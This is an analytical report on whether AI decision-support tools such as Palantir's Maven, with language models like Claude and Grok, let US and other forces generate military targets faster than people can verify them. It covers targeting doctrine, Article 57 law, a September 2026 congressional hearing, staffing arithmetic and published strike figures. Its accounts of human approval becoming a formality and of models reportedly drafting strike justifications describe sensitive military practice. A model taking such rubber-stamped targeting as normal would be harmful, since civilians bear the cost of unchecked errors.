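# The concern that AI military targeting outpaces human verification of targets

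## How a military target is found, checked and approved

Armed forces now use artificial intelligence to help find and rank possible targets, and the software produces them far faster than earlier methods did. Before an attack, people must still confirm that each target is what it appears to be, using checks that are older than the software. On 16 September 2026, witnesses at a hearing in the US Congress warned that this checking may be falling behind, and that people may then approve strikes without controlling them. Critics point to the US missile strike of 28 February 2026 on a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran, and to the software that Israel has used to recommend targets in Gaza. Officials and others blame old data and human error for the Minab strike.

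Verification means checking, before an attack, that a proposed target is what people believe it to be and that attacking it is lawful. Approval is an authorised person's decision that forces may strike it. The two usually go together, but an officer can approve a target that nobody has carefully verified.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the manual for targeting by the combined services, describes the US procedure in detail. A newer edition has replaced it, but outsiders mostly work from the 2018 text because only holders of a military access card can open current manuals online (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2025).

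### One building, from detection to strike

The following example is invented, but its steps follow the 2018 manual. Satellite images show lorries arriving at night at a two-storey concrete building on the edge of a town, and an analyst suspects that the enemy stores missile parts inside.

After detection, the analyst has a location and suspects that a building there is a military target. The analyst opens an electronic target folder, a set of linked pages for the images, intelligence and legal notes on the building, and gives the building a unique number.

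Identification comes next and accounts for most of the work. Targeting specialists have to establish what the building is for, exactly where it is and how much the enemy depends on it. Lorries seen at night could be visiting a missile depot or a food warehouse. The specialists build up the folder in three stages, each with a minimum set of data. They may treat the target as fully developed only when the intelligence is good enough to meet both the operational and the legal requirements for an attack.

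To tell a depot from a warehouse, analysts compare the images with other intelligence, such as intercepted calls, a source in the town and photographs from previous years. US forces also have a formal version of this check, called vetting, in which intelligence agencies outside the command review the target. The Joint Chiefs of Staff made vetting optional in their 2018 manual, and advised commanders to keep it for targets that analysts could easily mischaracterise or that may serve civilians as well as the military. They reasoned that vetting every target would strain the agencies and leave too little attention for the difficult cases, which shows that skilled checking was already scarce. Even if the agencies doubt a target, their assessment does not bind the commander.

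Staff also compare the building with the no-strike list, a register of protected places, such as schools, hospitals, religious sites and embassies, that forces must not attack. An older instruction, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *CJCSI 3160.01B* (2015), has separate stages for identifying an entry, verifying it, approving it and changing its status. The 2018 manual adds that staff update the list continuously. The list protects only the places that somebody has recorded correctly. If a clinic moved into the building last spring and nobody entered it, the search finds nothing, just as it would for a real depot. In 2018 the US kept its target lists and its no-strike lists in one national database, with copies on hundreds of linked computers around the world, so a correction or a mistake in that database could reach every command.

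The next step is to estimate civilian harm. Planners work through the likely effects of different weapons and recommend ways to reduce the damage, according to the trade newspaper Defense Daily. For example, a smaller bomb might spare a row of houses sixty metres from the building. Trained and certified staff normally make the estimate, and if the expected harm passes a threshold for the region, the decision goes up to the Secretary of Defense or the President. The manual rules out deciding by the numbers alone. But the estimate starts from the assumption that the target is military, so a careful estimate for the neighbouring houses does not protect the patients if the building is actually a clinic.

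Legal review happens at more than one point. Before the building can go on a list of valid targets, a validation board or similar body checks that striking it would serve the commander's aims and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement, the orders that limit when forces may fire. Once civilian harm has been estimated, a military lawyer can advise on proportionality, but the commander makes the decision. A strike is disproportionate if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

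When there is time to plan, the commander receives a draft list of targets in order of priority, with a briefing on the plan, and approves, rejects or changes the list. The invented building is one entry among many, and the commander's confidence in that entry depends on the work of people further down the chain of command.

Hours or days later, a crew receives the order. Before anyone fires, the crew and its controllers check that they are aiming at the building in the folder, that its position is correct and that the situation around it has not changed. If it becomes apparent that the building is no longer a lawful target, they must cancel or suspend the attack. How well this check works depends on what they can see. A pilot overhead with a good camera may notice children in a courtyard, but a crew launching a missile from hundreds of kilometres away may have no view of the building and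 must then rely on whoever last looked at it.

### Planned targets and sudden ones

The building went through deliberate targeting, in which staff prepare and review targets in advance. In dynamic targeting, forces respond at once to targets that appear during operations, usually within the current 24 hours. A typical example is a missile launcher that drives out of a tunnel. US forces divide dynamic targeting into six steps: find, fix (establish the exact position and identity), track, target (choose the means and get approval), engage, and assess (judge the result of the strike). People often call this sequence the kill chain.

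The same standards of evidence apply in principle to deliberate and dynamic targets, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledge that staff may know a dynamic target in less detail when they strike it. Their manual even allows a single aircraft to find, identify and attack a target, with a much shorter process of coordination and approval. Commanders accept more risk with dynamic targets because a launcher, for example, may fire or disappear while they deliberate. That reason for checking less thoroughly doesn't apply to a depot, which will still be there the next day.

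Planned targets have their own weakness, because the intelligence on them can go out of date before the attack. A building is a lawful target because of what it is, where it stands, or how the enemy uses or intends to use it, judged by the circumstances at the time of the attack. The manual's examples include a school, which can become a military objective if enemy troops take up position in it and may cease to be one if they leave. If analysts complete a target folder in March, by September the missile parts may have gone and a family may be living upstairs, and the folder will not show these changes unless somebody has looked again.

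For this reason, checking continues after a planned target is approved. During operations, staff are supposed to confirm that the target still matters to the plan and that they have its location right. Intelligence agencies should also get another chance to raise concerns, especially if a long time has passed since validation. This second check takes nearly as much skilled attention as the first, and it is easy to skip because the target has already been approved.

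### The legal duty to verify

The central rule is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and not a civilian or specially protected person or place. The analyst's superiors therefore cannot leave verification entirely to the analyst. Queguiner, in a review of Article 57 for the law journal of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), treats verification as one of several precautions an attacker must take, all limited to what is feasible.

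States generally read "feasible" as what is practicable in the circumstances at the time, including military considerations. A commander under missile fire may therefore check less than one who is choosing among depots in a quiet week. No rule fixes how many minutes or independent sources a check requires. The standard is harder to apply when an army decides to strike a thousand targets in a day and then has little time to check each one. The shortage of time could be seen as a circumstance of war or as the result of a choice the army could have made differently. The second reading seems better when the targets are buildings, since they cannot move, though the article's wording does not settle the question.

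The United States signed the Protocol but never ratified it. The ICRC holds that the duty to verify targets still binds every state under customary international law. The Department of Defense revised its law of war manual in July 2023. The revised manual describes a legal duty to presume that people and objects are protected from attack unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. A new section covers the obligation to take feasible precautions to verify targets.

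*2023 DoD Manual Revision*, an article from the Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy, quotes the manual's previous text as holding that "no presumption of civilian status exists for persons or objects". The article expresses doubt that the revision was wise. Under the new presumption, it is not enough that the invented building is missing from the no-strike list, and someone needs information that points to military use.

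The same revision lets commanders act quickly. The department stressed that the law does not stop them from acting "at the speed of relevance", even in high-intensity conflict, on a good-faith assessment of the information available at the time. So a commander who strikes the wrong building after relying in good faith on a flawed target folder has not necessarily broken the law. Whether the folder should have been better is a separate question about the people and the system that produced it.

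### Where the software comes in

Most public argument about AI in war has been about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once someone activates them. Tan (2026), however, reports in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what the term means. The Pentagon's policy for such weapons, Directive 3000.09, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

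A decision-support system finds, ranks or recommends targets or plans, but it leaves the decision to a person and does not launch weapons itself. A report for the ICRC describes these systems as computer tools whose analyses, recommendations and predictions inform human decisions, including decisions on whom, what or where to attack. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, observe that they have received little scrutiny compared with autonomous weapons. The Stockholm research institute SIPRI (2025) compared the two kinds of system and found that both affect the part people play in targeting decisions.

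In the example of the building, AI can be used at nearly every step before approval. Image-recognition software can pick out the lorries. Other programs can match them with intercepted signals, suggest that the site is a depot and rank it against other candidates. *Applying precautions in target verification with AI decision support systems* lists possible uses that include proposing targets, calculating the expected collateral damage and suggesting a course of action. The main American system, Palantir's Maven Smart System, combines data from many sources and moves possible targets through the steps to approval.

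None of this has to weaken verification. A program that compares every planned target with that morning's images could catch the clinic missing from the folder. In a 2025 submission to the United Nations, the ICRC accepted that well-designed decision support may help to reduce civilian harm, but insisted that the people who use a system, not the system itself, have to comply with the law. But Zhou and Greipl (2024) argue in *Artificial intelligence in military decision-making* that the way these systems work makes it harder for people to exercise judgement. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when there is evidence against it. The 2018 manual, which classed its own targeting software as decision support, already warned specialists against "the temptation to rely on automation for targeting expertise" and noted that automated feeds could lead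 to decisions based on inaccurate or expired information.

Suppose five analysts each work ten hours a day and a proper check takes two hours. Together they can verify 25 targets a day. If software now proposes 100 a day, they can keep checking properly and leave 75 waiting, which is slow and may be a military disadvantage. Or they can clear all 100 by spending half an hour on each. If half an hour is too short to catch errors, the check has become a formality, even though a person still approves every target. More analysts would ease the problem, and so would software that makes a sound check quicker. Turse (2026) reported in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the Pentagon had cut key staff who worked to protect civilians and had developed an AI assistant to speed up work.

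To judge how well a target was checked, it helps to ask what each person involved looked at, how old it was, and whether anyone had the time and standing to reject the target. The phrase "a human decides" does not distinguish a commander whose staff spent three weeks on a building and sent someone to look at it from an officer who accepts a recommendation on a screen after a few seconds. Counting the people involved does not help much either. An analyst, a planner, a lawyer and a commander may all have approved the building, but if each of them relied on the same label in the same folder, their four decisions rest on one piece of evidence.

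## The congressional hearing of September 2026

On the evening of the hearing, Military Times, a news outlet that covers the US armed forces, reported that witnesses had warned Congress that human approval may not be enough to secure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026). In the article's headline, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, "authenticate" means to verify a target.

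The witnesses testified before the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan House body that holds hearings on human rights around the world. Its co-chairs are James McGovern, a Democrat, and Chris Smith, a Republican. The commission has no legislative jurisdiction, so it cannot pass or amend a bill or send one to the full House, but it can put testimony on the public record and draw other members' attention to a problem. A binding rule on targeting would have to go through other committees, chiefly the Armed Services committees, which draft the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets defence policy. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* describes a move in Congress to govern AI targeting software.

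The speed of targeting was only one subject of the hearing. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, announced an inquiry into what military AI means for human rights in general. It listed decision-support systems alongside autonomous targeting tools and included "the erosion of meaningful human control" among several concerns. The documents that the commission placed in the record include a magazine article on Israel's Lavender system, the ICRC's 2025 submission to the United Nations, a study of how the terrorist group Boko Haram uses AI, and a New York Times report on three Ukrainians killed by a drone.

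*Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026) describes a Russian attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, in which software guided the drones with no operator in control. The drones' makers had trained the software to attack fuel canisters, and it had identified some near a petrol station. One drone misjudged its path and exploded near three people who were running for shelter. The case is evidence about autonomous weapons, whereas the warning in Military Times concerned decisions that a person still approves. No person approved the drone's target during the flight, so the case cannot show that approval has become a formality.

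### The witnesses and their organisations

Amanda Klasing directs government relations for Amnesty International USA. Three months before the hearing, she wrote to the House Armed Services Committee about the next defence bill, in *Amnesty International USA's Recommendations for FY27 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) Markup* (2026). Anna Mysyshyn co-founded and directs the Institute for Innovative Governance.

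Steven Feldstein is a senior fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign-policy research institute, and wrote *Bytes and Bullets*, a book about technology companies and modern warfare. He was also a panelist in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI, Drones, and the War in Iran*. Deborah Brown is deputy director for technology and human rights at Human Rights Watch, which released her opening statement on the day of the hearing, according to Targeted News Service.

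Joe Chapa is a research fellow in applied ethics at the University of Massachusetts Boston. His Marine Corps University biography lists him as an Air Force lieutenant colonel who had been the service's chief responsible AI ethics officer at the Pentagon. He holds a doctorate in philosophy from Oxford, with a thesis on the limits of liability in war.

Amnesty and Human Rights Watch had both published proposals in June. These proposals give the organisations' positions, which Klasing and Brown may have expressed differently at the hearing.

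Human Rights Watch, in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN talks in Geneva, urged states to stop using any AI system "as the basis for targeting decisions" until they had met a list of conditions. The systems would have to be predictable and explainable, exclude unreliable data and data gathered in breach of human rights, and remain under meaningful human control, with speed and scale held "within the cognitive capacities of users". The limit on speed and scale most directly addresses the worry about pace, because it would restrict the work to what people can follow, however much the software can produce. States would still have to turn it into a rule that officers could apply, such as a maximum number of targets per analyst per day.

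Besides its concern about speed, the organisation argues that armies adopt AI before anyone has tested it adequately, since simulations and trials reveal only some of the ways it can fail and data from one war may be a poor guide to another. It also argues that users tend to defer to an output even when they cannot see how the software reached it. Slowing down would not remove these two problems. If the software has mislabelled a clinic and the analyst has no other information, another hour of review will not reveal the error.

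Article 57 leaves open whether a shortage of time is a circumstance of war or the attacker's own doing. Human Rights Watch holds that a party that chooses an AI-enabled method, and so leaves itself less time to verify targets, cannot use the lack of time as an excuse. That view is harder to apply when the enemy sets the pace, as when a missile launcher is about to fire.

Amnesty International's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026), also in the hearing record, is aimed at suppliers as well as armies. Its signatories, who include the digital rights group Access Now, want governments and technology firms to stop supplying AI for any step of the kill chain because they say it makes attacks faster and larger and creates new risks for accountability.

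Amnesty's proposed halt, taken literally, would also remove software that checks a planned target against that morning's images. Human Rights Watch's wording is less restrictive. It might allow an analyst to use software to sort the images and then verify the building from other evidence, though lawyers could argue about whether AI was still the "basis" of the decision.

Other groups that want stricter rules are less hostile to the technology. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), for instance, accepts that there is a serious case for autonomy in military systems, including targeting and decision support, but calls for urgent attention to its spread into ground and urban operations. The Pentagon's AI chief, Stanley (2026), told the House Armed Services Committee in May that the Maven team had placed engineers alongside military users to build tools that "amplify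 human judgment".

The opening sentence of the Military Times report links to an earlier story about the Minab strike and the Pentagon's AI targeting. Amnesty International USA has presented the strike as a result of weaker safeguards and cuts to the offices that work to reduce civilian harm, a criticism that would apply even if no software had been involved. Human Rights Watch wrote that some critics attribute targeting errors in the Iran campaign to over-reliance on AI.

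### The argument in five premises

The concern that targeting outpaces verification rests on five premises:

1. AI raises the number of targets that an armed force proposes.
2. The capacity to verify targets does not rise as fast.
3. Commanders will not let the extra targets wait.
4. Staff therefore spend less time checking each target.
5. A shorter check misses errors that a full check would have caught.

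The third premise determines which of two outcomes follows. If commanders let the extra targets wait, verification stays sound but becomes a bottleneck. If they insist on keeping up the pace, approval can become a formality. An officer who complains that human review holds up the war and a critic who complains that it is empty may therefore be describing the same mismatch. A single force can have both problems, with targets queuing for legal review while image analysts approve targets with little scrutiny.

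The five analysts in the earlier example can properly verify 25 targets a day, while the software proposes 100. For illustration, this example assumes that 4% of proposals are wrong, that a full two-hour check catches 90% of errors and a half-hour check catches 50%, and that forces strike every target the analysts clear. With full checks, the analysts review 25 targets a day, of which one on average is wrong, and they miss a wrong target about once every ten days. If they instead spend half an hour on each of the 100 targets, they see an average of four wrong targets a day and miss two. Checking four times as many targets this way leads to twenty times as many mistaken strikes.

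Worse checking explains only part of that increase. If the half-hour check were as good as the full one, the analysts would still let through four mistakes in ten days instead of one, because they would be clearing four times as many targets. A commander could then truthfully say that checking was as careful as ever, even though mistaken strikes had quadrupled. The five premises leave out this effect of volume, which matters to anyone who hopes better checking software will solve the problem.

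Staff could also give doubtful targets the full two hours and the rest a quick look, an option the premises leave out. The five analysts have 50 working hours a day in total, so 20 doubtful targets would take 40 hours and leave seven and a half minutes for each of the other 80. US doctrine already rations outside vetting this way. But the method works only if staff can tell in advance which targets are doubtful, and a depot that became a clinic last spring would not look doubtful.

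### Evidence that could refute the premises

Four of the premises are factual claims: that proposals have increased, the capacity to check them has lagged, checks have become shorter, and shorter checks miss more. The claim about commanders is also factual, but it concerns a choice, and a commander could make it false at any time by ordering staff to let targets wait.

There is good evidence that AI has made targeting faster. Stanley testified that the time needed to "synchronize targeting" in US Central Command's region had fallen from weeks to hours. Human Rights Watch cites Project ASGARD, a British prototype whose backers said, after a NATO exercise in Estonia in 2025, that it could cut the targeting cycle from hours or days to minutes. Both examples measure how long targeting takes rather than how many targets are proposed. An army might use the time saved to handle the same number of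 targets sooner, or to check them better. Counting the targets that staff nominated per day before and after they adopted the software would test the premise directly.

It is harder to judge whether verification has lagged, and a large number of strikes does not prove that it has. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* gives a White House figure of more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. If a proper check takes two hours, about 70 analysts working ten-hour days could have verified them all. If it takes thirty hours, the work would have needed about a thousand analysts. Both durations are guesses, and the conclusion depends on them. Staff may also have verified many of the targets before the war began, which would reduce the daily workload but mean relying on older information.

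Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an illustrated account of a fictional attack, argues that human analysts cannot process data at the speed militaries demand, so armies rely more on AI. That is plausible for the first sifting of images and signals, but the later check on each target need not fall behind too, since software that does the sifting could free analysts for verification. Whether it has done so depends on staffing. If the Pentagon cut civilian-protection posts while it brought in AI, as Turse reported, capacity may have fallen as the load grew. Figures for the qualified staff hours spent on each approved target would be better evidence than any general account of the technology.

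The premise that commanders will not let targets wait is strongest when waiting could get people killed. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine* gives the example of Octopus, a Ukrainian interceptor that can destroy incoming drones without a person approving each interception. In a mass attack, requiring that approval could lead to more civilian and military deaths. When the target is a building, the pressure to act quickly usually comes from the attacker's own plan, such as hitting many sites before the enemy can react.

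Political promises about human control do little to stop human checks on targets from getting shorter. Good Morning America (2026) reported that President Trump told Time magazine in April that a human would always make lethal decisions. An officer with ten seconds for each target would satisfy that promise. The promise also rules out dropping human approval altogether, so unless the pace of targeting slows or staff numbers grow, officers will have to rush their approvals.

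The evidence that checks have become shorter is weaker. The Cipher Brief raises this possibility for Avengers, a Ukrainian system that picks out possible targets, and asks at what point exhausted analysts start to rubber-stamp recommendations they cannot properly re-examine. Ukrainian officials reply that the system is meant to filter and does not replace human judgement. Records of how long each reviewer had a target folder open and what else they consulted would be better evidence than either statement. The share of targets that reviewers reject is less useful, because a low share could mean either that the software is accurate or that nobody is looking closely.

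To find out whether reviewers miss more errors when they have less time, an armed force would have to know which targets were wrong. It could plant false targets in an exercise and count how many reviewers catch at different speeds. It could also investigate a random sample of real strikes, because investigating only those that caused an outcry would miss unreported mistakes.

The Pentagon would hold most of these records, and the members of Congress best placed to ask for them have not always wanted to. *House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used*, a NOTUS article published during the Iran war, reported that leading members of the House Armed Services Committee acknowledged having no clear picture of how the military was using AI in the conflict. The committee's chairman, Mike Rogers, told NOTUS, "My plate is full already, I'm not looking for detail like that."

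Pressure has grown since then. According to the Friends Committee on National Legislation's *Challenging the Pentagon's Push for Weaponized AI* (2026), more than 160 members of both chambers have demanded to know what caused the Minab strike. The answers would explain only one strike, while the premises are about thousands of targets. *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) proposes broader questions for lawmakers to ask defence officials about AI in targeting and the protections against civilian harm.

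## Maven Smart System and the pace of US targeting in Iran

From the first day of the war, 28 February 2026, US forces used the Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the Pentagon, to find targets in Iran and match weapons to them. The software did much of the searching and sorting that analysts used to do by hand. Whether verification kept up depends largely on how commanders used the time this saved.

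### From sensor to strike order

The fullest public description of Maven is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* by CSIS, a Washington research institute. It draws on official demonstrations, unpublished Palantir documents and *Project Maven*, a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. According to Manson, the version at US Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the war, took in data from 179 sources in 2024. People in the industry told CSIS that the number has since grown significantly. The sources include drone video, satellite and radar images, intercepted signals and documents. Officials say Maven also processes about 6 million pages of text a day, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026).

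The software puts all this on one map. Computer-vision models, which learn to recognise kinds of object in images, then draw a yellow box around anything that might be a target. In the invented example of the building with the lorries, the boxes would appear around the lorries. A user can confirm or correct each label, which CSIS describes as quick and straightforward. But this only establishes that the objects are lorries, and somebody still has to find out what the building is for.

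Once a user accepts an object as a possible target, Maven moves it through the remaining stages. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) describes a public demonstration of this process in March 2026 by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief. "Left click, right click, left click," Stanley said, and the object becomes a "detection" that goes into a workflow. The software proposes ways to attack it and ranks the available aircraft or other weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result in the same interface. Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026) cites a New Yorker report that a person needed four clicks to go from identifying a target to destroying it.

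Stanley said the same work used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections from one to another by hand. Croxton (2026), *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, gives Stanley's figure as "six, eight, ten". Ending these transfers improves accuracy because each one gave somebody a chance to mistype a coordinate, but it may also remove people who would have seen the target and might have asked what the building was.

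In the demonstration, Stanley went from identifying the target to a course of action to "actioning" it, without mentioning vetting, the no-strike list or legal review. That doesn't mean that US forces skip these steps. A former senior defence official complained to DefenseScoop that the video gave a partial picture of the system and led people to conclude, wrongly in the official's view, that AI was running the war.

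### What Claude and Grok reportedly did

Maven added large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, after image recognition. Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official, said in Lee (2026), *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI*, that a model in 2019 could detect 20 people in a photograph. He said a newer one can also identify that none of them were there the day before and that they are standing beside a vehicle with a known range, which amounts to a first draft of the intelligence report. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven, told Manson that language models can also find patterns over time in thousands of detections. An anonymous official in Manson's book said language models brought a fivefold increase in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold increase from computer vision.

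Palantir supplies these functions through a separate layer of software that can use models from several companies, but few models were available on classified networks. Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on those networks, after partnering with Palantir in November 2024. CSIS says Anthropic's model Claude has powered Maven's language functions "to date".

Accounts of what Claude did in Iran vary. In Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026), a scholar at the university who is a former naval intelligence officer says that Maven identifies potential targets and Claude helps planners sort the information and set priorities. Sources familiar with the operations went further, telling CNN that tools like Claude had sifted the data to flag potential targets for commanders (Lyngaas, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*).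 Air Force Times makes the strongest claim, that Claude ranked targets by importance "semi-autonomously" and drafted a legal justification for each strike.

If that last claim is right, it matters more for verification than the ranking does, because looking for a flaw in a plausible, finished justification is a different job for a lawyer from working out whether the strike is lawful.

Stanley has since credited another company's model. In a sworn declaration in June 2026, Stanley wrote that a government version of Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, had made possible "greatly increased operational efficiency" in the first four days of strikes. C4ISRNET's *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (2026) explains that the Justice Department filed the declaration to help get a lawsuit dismissed. The suit was against a Musk-owned power plant in Mississippi that supplies the data centres behind Grok,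 so the government had a reason to stress how much the military needed the model. Grok and Claude may both have been running. eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran* describes a project that moved from Claude to other providers, but the sources disagree about what was in use on 28 February.

By then the Pentagon and Anthropic had fallen out. Anthropic would not drop contract terms that barred the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and for lethal weapons that fire without a person's decision. The Pentagon responded by labelling the company a supply-chain risk, which obliged defense contractors to remove Claude from their Pentagon work. *Federal Court Strikes Down Pentagon AI Ban* (Prior, 2026) reports that a federal judge permanently blocked the label in August. Anthropic's two restrictions did not cover how carefully a person must check a target that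 Claude has helped to rank.

### From Project Maven to a programme for every service

The idea of combining scattered data is older than the AI. In 2011, Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who later became Project Maven's founding director, helped bring Palantir's data software to US forces in Afghanistan. According to a review of Manson's book in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, the software revealed that US forces had raided one location at least 20 times, which no single unit's records would have shown. Combining data can therefore improve a check as well as speed it up.

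The Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017 to have software watch drone video and alert an analyst when something appeared. Analysts were watching the video for sixteen hours a day, and Stanley said in the demonstration that they got tired and distracted and missed things. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took its place. Over the following years Maven grew from a tool that spotted objects into one that also tracked them, recommended weapons and handled the orders. In May 2024 Palantir won a five-year contract for the Maven Smart System worth up to $480 million, and a year later the Pentagon raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion.

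On 9 March 2026, ten days into the war, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make Maven a programme of record for all the services by the end of September. According to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026), which is based on the memo itself, this status brings a dedicated line in the defence budget and a place in the Pentagon's five-year spending plan. It is unclear whether officials met the deadline. Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026) still described the change as an instruction on 22 September.

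Use of Maven has spread. Stanley told a House subcommittee in May that every combatant command and most of the services used it, according to the transcript in Rev's *Military Innovation Hearing*. A licence that took effect on 1 October opened it to the entire Marine Corps, including the reserves. The Coast Guard also wants it, as Harper (2026) reported in *Coast Guard’s updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System*. The Pentagon counted about 50,000 users in January and more than 100,000 in September. Many of them do work unrelated to strikes, such as logistics or filing situation reports, so the total doesn't measure how many people check targets.

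Training on Maven has lagged behind its use. Emelia Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University, told DefenseScoop that Maven had no formalised training because it had not been a programme of record. In February 2026, the month the war began, army instructors were running a first week of lessons for trainers and still had to develop a standard eight-hour course for operators, according to the U.S. Army in *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system*. Eight hours is not much time to learn when to distrust a label, though it may well be enough to learn the menus. Feinberg's memo promises "rigorous testing and evaluation standards" and clear accountability, which would help if officials also measured how well users catch errors.

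### Published figures on pace, staffing and accuracy

The best-known figure for the war, reported by The Washington Post, is more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. CSIS calls this a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven but doesn't give the earlier count. The 96-hour figure comes from Stanley's sworn declaration, which Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* confirmed as authentic. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, gave a third total in a video on 11 March, as DefenseScoop reported. Stanley gave Congress the 38-day total.

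| Period, from 28 February 2026 | Targets struck | Average per day | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | more than 1,000 | 1,000 | CSIS |
| First 96 hours | more than 2,000 | 500 | Task & Purpose |
| To 11 March (12 days) | more than 5,500 | 460 | DefenseScoop |
| 38 days | more than 13,000 | 340 | Stanley |

The averages come from dividing rounded totals, and the 96-hour figure may include only strikes involving Maven. Even so, the first day was exceptional. If the first two figures count the same thing, US forces struck about as many targets that day as in the next three combined.

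The most quoted staffing figure comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024. An assessment that CSIS quotes found that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people, using Maven, could match the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq war. That cell had more than 2,000 staff and a reputation as the most efficient in US military history. The assessment compares an exercise with a war, and the finding as quoted covers output but not how many of the 20-person cell's targets were wrong.

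Stanley made a similar point about the war in written testimony, saying that in Iraq and Afghanistan "scaling operations meant scaling people" and that Maven had brought a fundamental shift. Stanley meant this as praise, but it is close to the critics' premise that the number of targets can now rise without a matching rise in the number of people who look at them. Air Force Times, citing Politico, reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's centre for civilian protection by about 90% and CENTCOM's civilian casualty assessment team from ten people to one.

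The accuracy figures in circulation are old. Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 showed Maven identifying objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Its rate fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. At the 60% rate, a reviewer would have to correct about 400 of every 1,000 labels Maven produced in ordinary conditions. In 2021, an experimental Air Force targeting AI, separate from Maven, was right about 25% of the time in real conditions, while its confidence score was 90%. Reviewers who used that score to decide which targets needed a closer look would have chosen the wrong ones.

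Image recognition has improved since then, and 60% is probably too low for the software that US forces used in Iran, but officials have been vague about its accuracy. Stanley told Congress in May 2026 that advanced AI sifts data faster than any analyst alone and "often more accurately". CSIS writes that "by all accounts" Maven has improved dramatically since the army exercises. Neither statement gives a measured accuracy rate. A new figure would answer only part of the question, because all these rates measure how well software recognises objects. A model that never mistook a lorry for a bus could still classify a clinic as a depot and put it forward as a target.

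### How much checking a thousand targets needs

A thousand targets in 24 hours is about 42 an hour. If one person needs 30 minutes to check each target, checking them all takes 500 hours of work, which would require about 21 people working nonstop for the full day or 50 people working ten-hour shifts. At two hours per target, the time assumed for a proper check in the example of the five analysts, it takes 2,000 hours, or 200 ten-hour shifts. At 20 seconds per target, the time one officer in Gaza reportedly spent, one person could check them all in under six hours.

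The general rule is that a backlog grows whenever

arrivals per hour > number of checkers × checks per hour by each

Ten people who each take 30 minutes to check a target can check 20 an hour. If 42 targets arrive each hour, the backlog grows by about 22 an hour and reaches about 520 after a day. Checking those would take the same ten people another 26 hours, even if no new targets arrived.

A commander in that position has the same choices as with the five analysts: let the targets wait, add people or better tools until the team can check 42 an hour, or have the ten people spend about 14 minutes on each target instead of 30. Better tools and hastier checks both reduce the time spent per target, so a timesheet can't show which one happened without a record of the steps that were shortened or dropped. The check is just as good if a tool saves the ten minutes an analyst used to spend looking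 for last week's satellite image, but it is worse if the analyst no longer opens the image.

In practice, checking also has several stages, and the slowest one limits the overall pace. Suppose image analysts keep up with 42 targets an hour, or about a thousand a day, but each target also needs five minutes from a lawyer. A thousand targets would then require 83 hours of legal work, so three lawyers working around the clock would fall behind, while four would keep up. Software that detects targets faster would lengthen the lawyers' queue without speeding up their reviews.

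Final approval may rest with one commander. Commanders approve lists of targets and delegate, so the time they spend on each target is a poor measure of how well their staff checked it. A commander who did approve a thousand targets one at a time in 24 hours, without sleeping, would have about 86 seconds for each.

### Prepared targets and new ones

The main objection to these calculations is that the number of strikes per day does not show how long staff spent checking each target. An air force can hit a thousand buildings in a day after spending three years studying them. Many targets on the first day of a planned war have been studied in advance, since the locations of naval bases and missile factories are already known, and US forces had already bombed Iran in 2025. If staff had carefully reviewed all thousand targets beforehand, the strike rate on 28 February would reflect the number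 of aircraft and missiles available and would not be evidence of hasty checking.

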